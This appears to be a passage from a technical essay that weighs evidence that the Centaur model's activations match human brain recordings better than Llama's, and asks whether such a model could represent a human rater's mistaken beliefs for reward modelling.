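The weighted sum is a linear probe with brain activity as its label. The researchers fitted it separately for Centaur and Llama, and averaged the correlations over people and regions. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer, and both did much better than a conventional cognitive model. Da Pelo and colleagues put Centaur's highest correlation at about 0.37, which corresponds to roughly 14% of the variation in activity, and note that its lead over Llama shrinks in the deeper layers.

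The second analysis used brain recordings of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, such as "That is such a beautiful picture!" Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013) when the researchers pooled all the layers, but the gain was not significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that training on experiments hadn't damaged the model's match to the brain in an unrelated setting. The result supports that, but it is little evidence that the match improved.

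So the case for more human-like activations rests on the two-step task. The significance reported for that task is probably overstated, because the comparison counts 11,374 measurements, apparently one for each region of each participant's brain (94 × 121), and regions of the same brain are far from independent. Still, a gain at every layer is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the gain could consist of

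Centaur predicted activity most accurately in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the buttons. The *Nature* paper suggests that Centaur may do well there because it predicts choices well. If a region's activity depends on which button somebody is about to press, then a model that predicts the button will also predict the region's activity, whatever else it represents. Centaur also beat Llama in the accumbens, a region involved in processing rewards, so button presses may not fully explain its results. But the text also includes the rewards, which may help explain the accumbens result.

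Response times raise the same difficulty. People take longer over choices they are less sure about, and Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model with more accurate choice probabilities will also have a more accurate measure of uncertainty, so the result is not independent evidence.

Fine-tuning could even improve the match without adding any information. As with the birth-year probes, the regression penalises large weights. Along a direction where the activations have variance s², the share of the unpenalised weight that survives is

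s² / (s² + λ/n)

where λ is again the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Suppose Llama already encodes the upcoming choice, but faintly, so that s² is a quarter of λ/n. The regression then keeps 20% of the weight. If fine-tuning doubles the spread of the activations along that direction, s² quadruples and the regression keeps 50%. The choice now counts for more against irrelevant directions, and the predictions improve, though Llama had the same information all along. Binz and colleagues tuned λ, but one value applied to every direction in a given regression, so turning up a useful direction would still help. The compression in the second step favours larger signals in the same way.

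Other work gives more general reasons to be careful with such comparisons. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (2025) tried to predict brain activity in people playing Super Mario Bros. A trained game-playing network, an untrained one and the raw contents of the game's memory all did about equally well, and none of them worked for new levels. Binz and colleagues tested each participant on a new block of the same task, which is closer to a familiar level than to a new one. For models of vision, EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) reports that larger scale improves the match to behaviour while the match to the brain levels off.

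Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show directly how easy it is to get a high correlation. They gave general-purpose models one example list of the activity in 14 brain regions, then asked them to produce such a list for every decision. The best model's lists correlated with the real ones at 0.93, but this measures something different from the 0.37. Suppose three regions have average activity of 10, 5 and 1, and each varies by up to 0.5 from trial to trial. A model that writes "10, 5, 1" every time will get a correlation close to 1 across the regions without predicting any of the changes over time. Binz and colleagues had to predict those changes. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their models may partly have reproduced the profile in the example, and they don't present the two figures as comparable.

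### Brain activity and a rater's mistaken belief

Even a larger and more certain gain in the brain comparison would not make Centaur a stand-in for a rater's beliefs. Binz and colleagues fitted new weights for each model, so Centaur and Llama could score equally well while representing the same information in different directions. A reward probe, however, has to work on both models without refitting. Centaur's small corrections may leave most directions unchanged, but the brain comparison doesn't test this.

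A brain recording isn't a record of a belief either. Two raters in a scanner might both approve the clip of the robot hand, one because she believes the hand grasped the ball, and the other because he saw it miss but pressed the wrong button. A model that predicts the button press would predict activity in both raters' motor cortex equally well, but a belief model has to capture the difference in what they believe. Centaur's training loss doesn't require it to capture that difference, since the loss depends only on the response.

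People in the two-step task do have mistaken beliefs, such as when they keep trusting an alien whose chances of handing over treasure have fallen. But Centaur is given only the same history as the participant, so it has no better information to replace with the participant's belief. With the robot hand, the stand-in for the rater would have to represent a grasp even though the original model can detect the miss, and predicting choices between aliens doesn't train it to do that.

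In one published result, Centaur did slightly better than Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Training on human choices had therefore made its answers a little more truthful. But the questions call for the correct answer rather than the one a participant would give, so Centaur might still reproduce misconceptions in a transcript of someone who held them.
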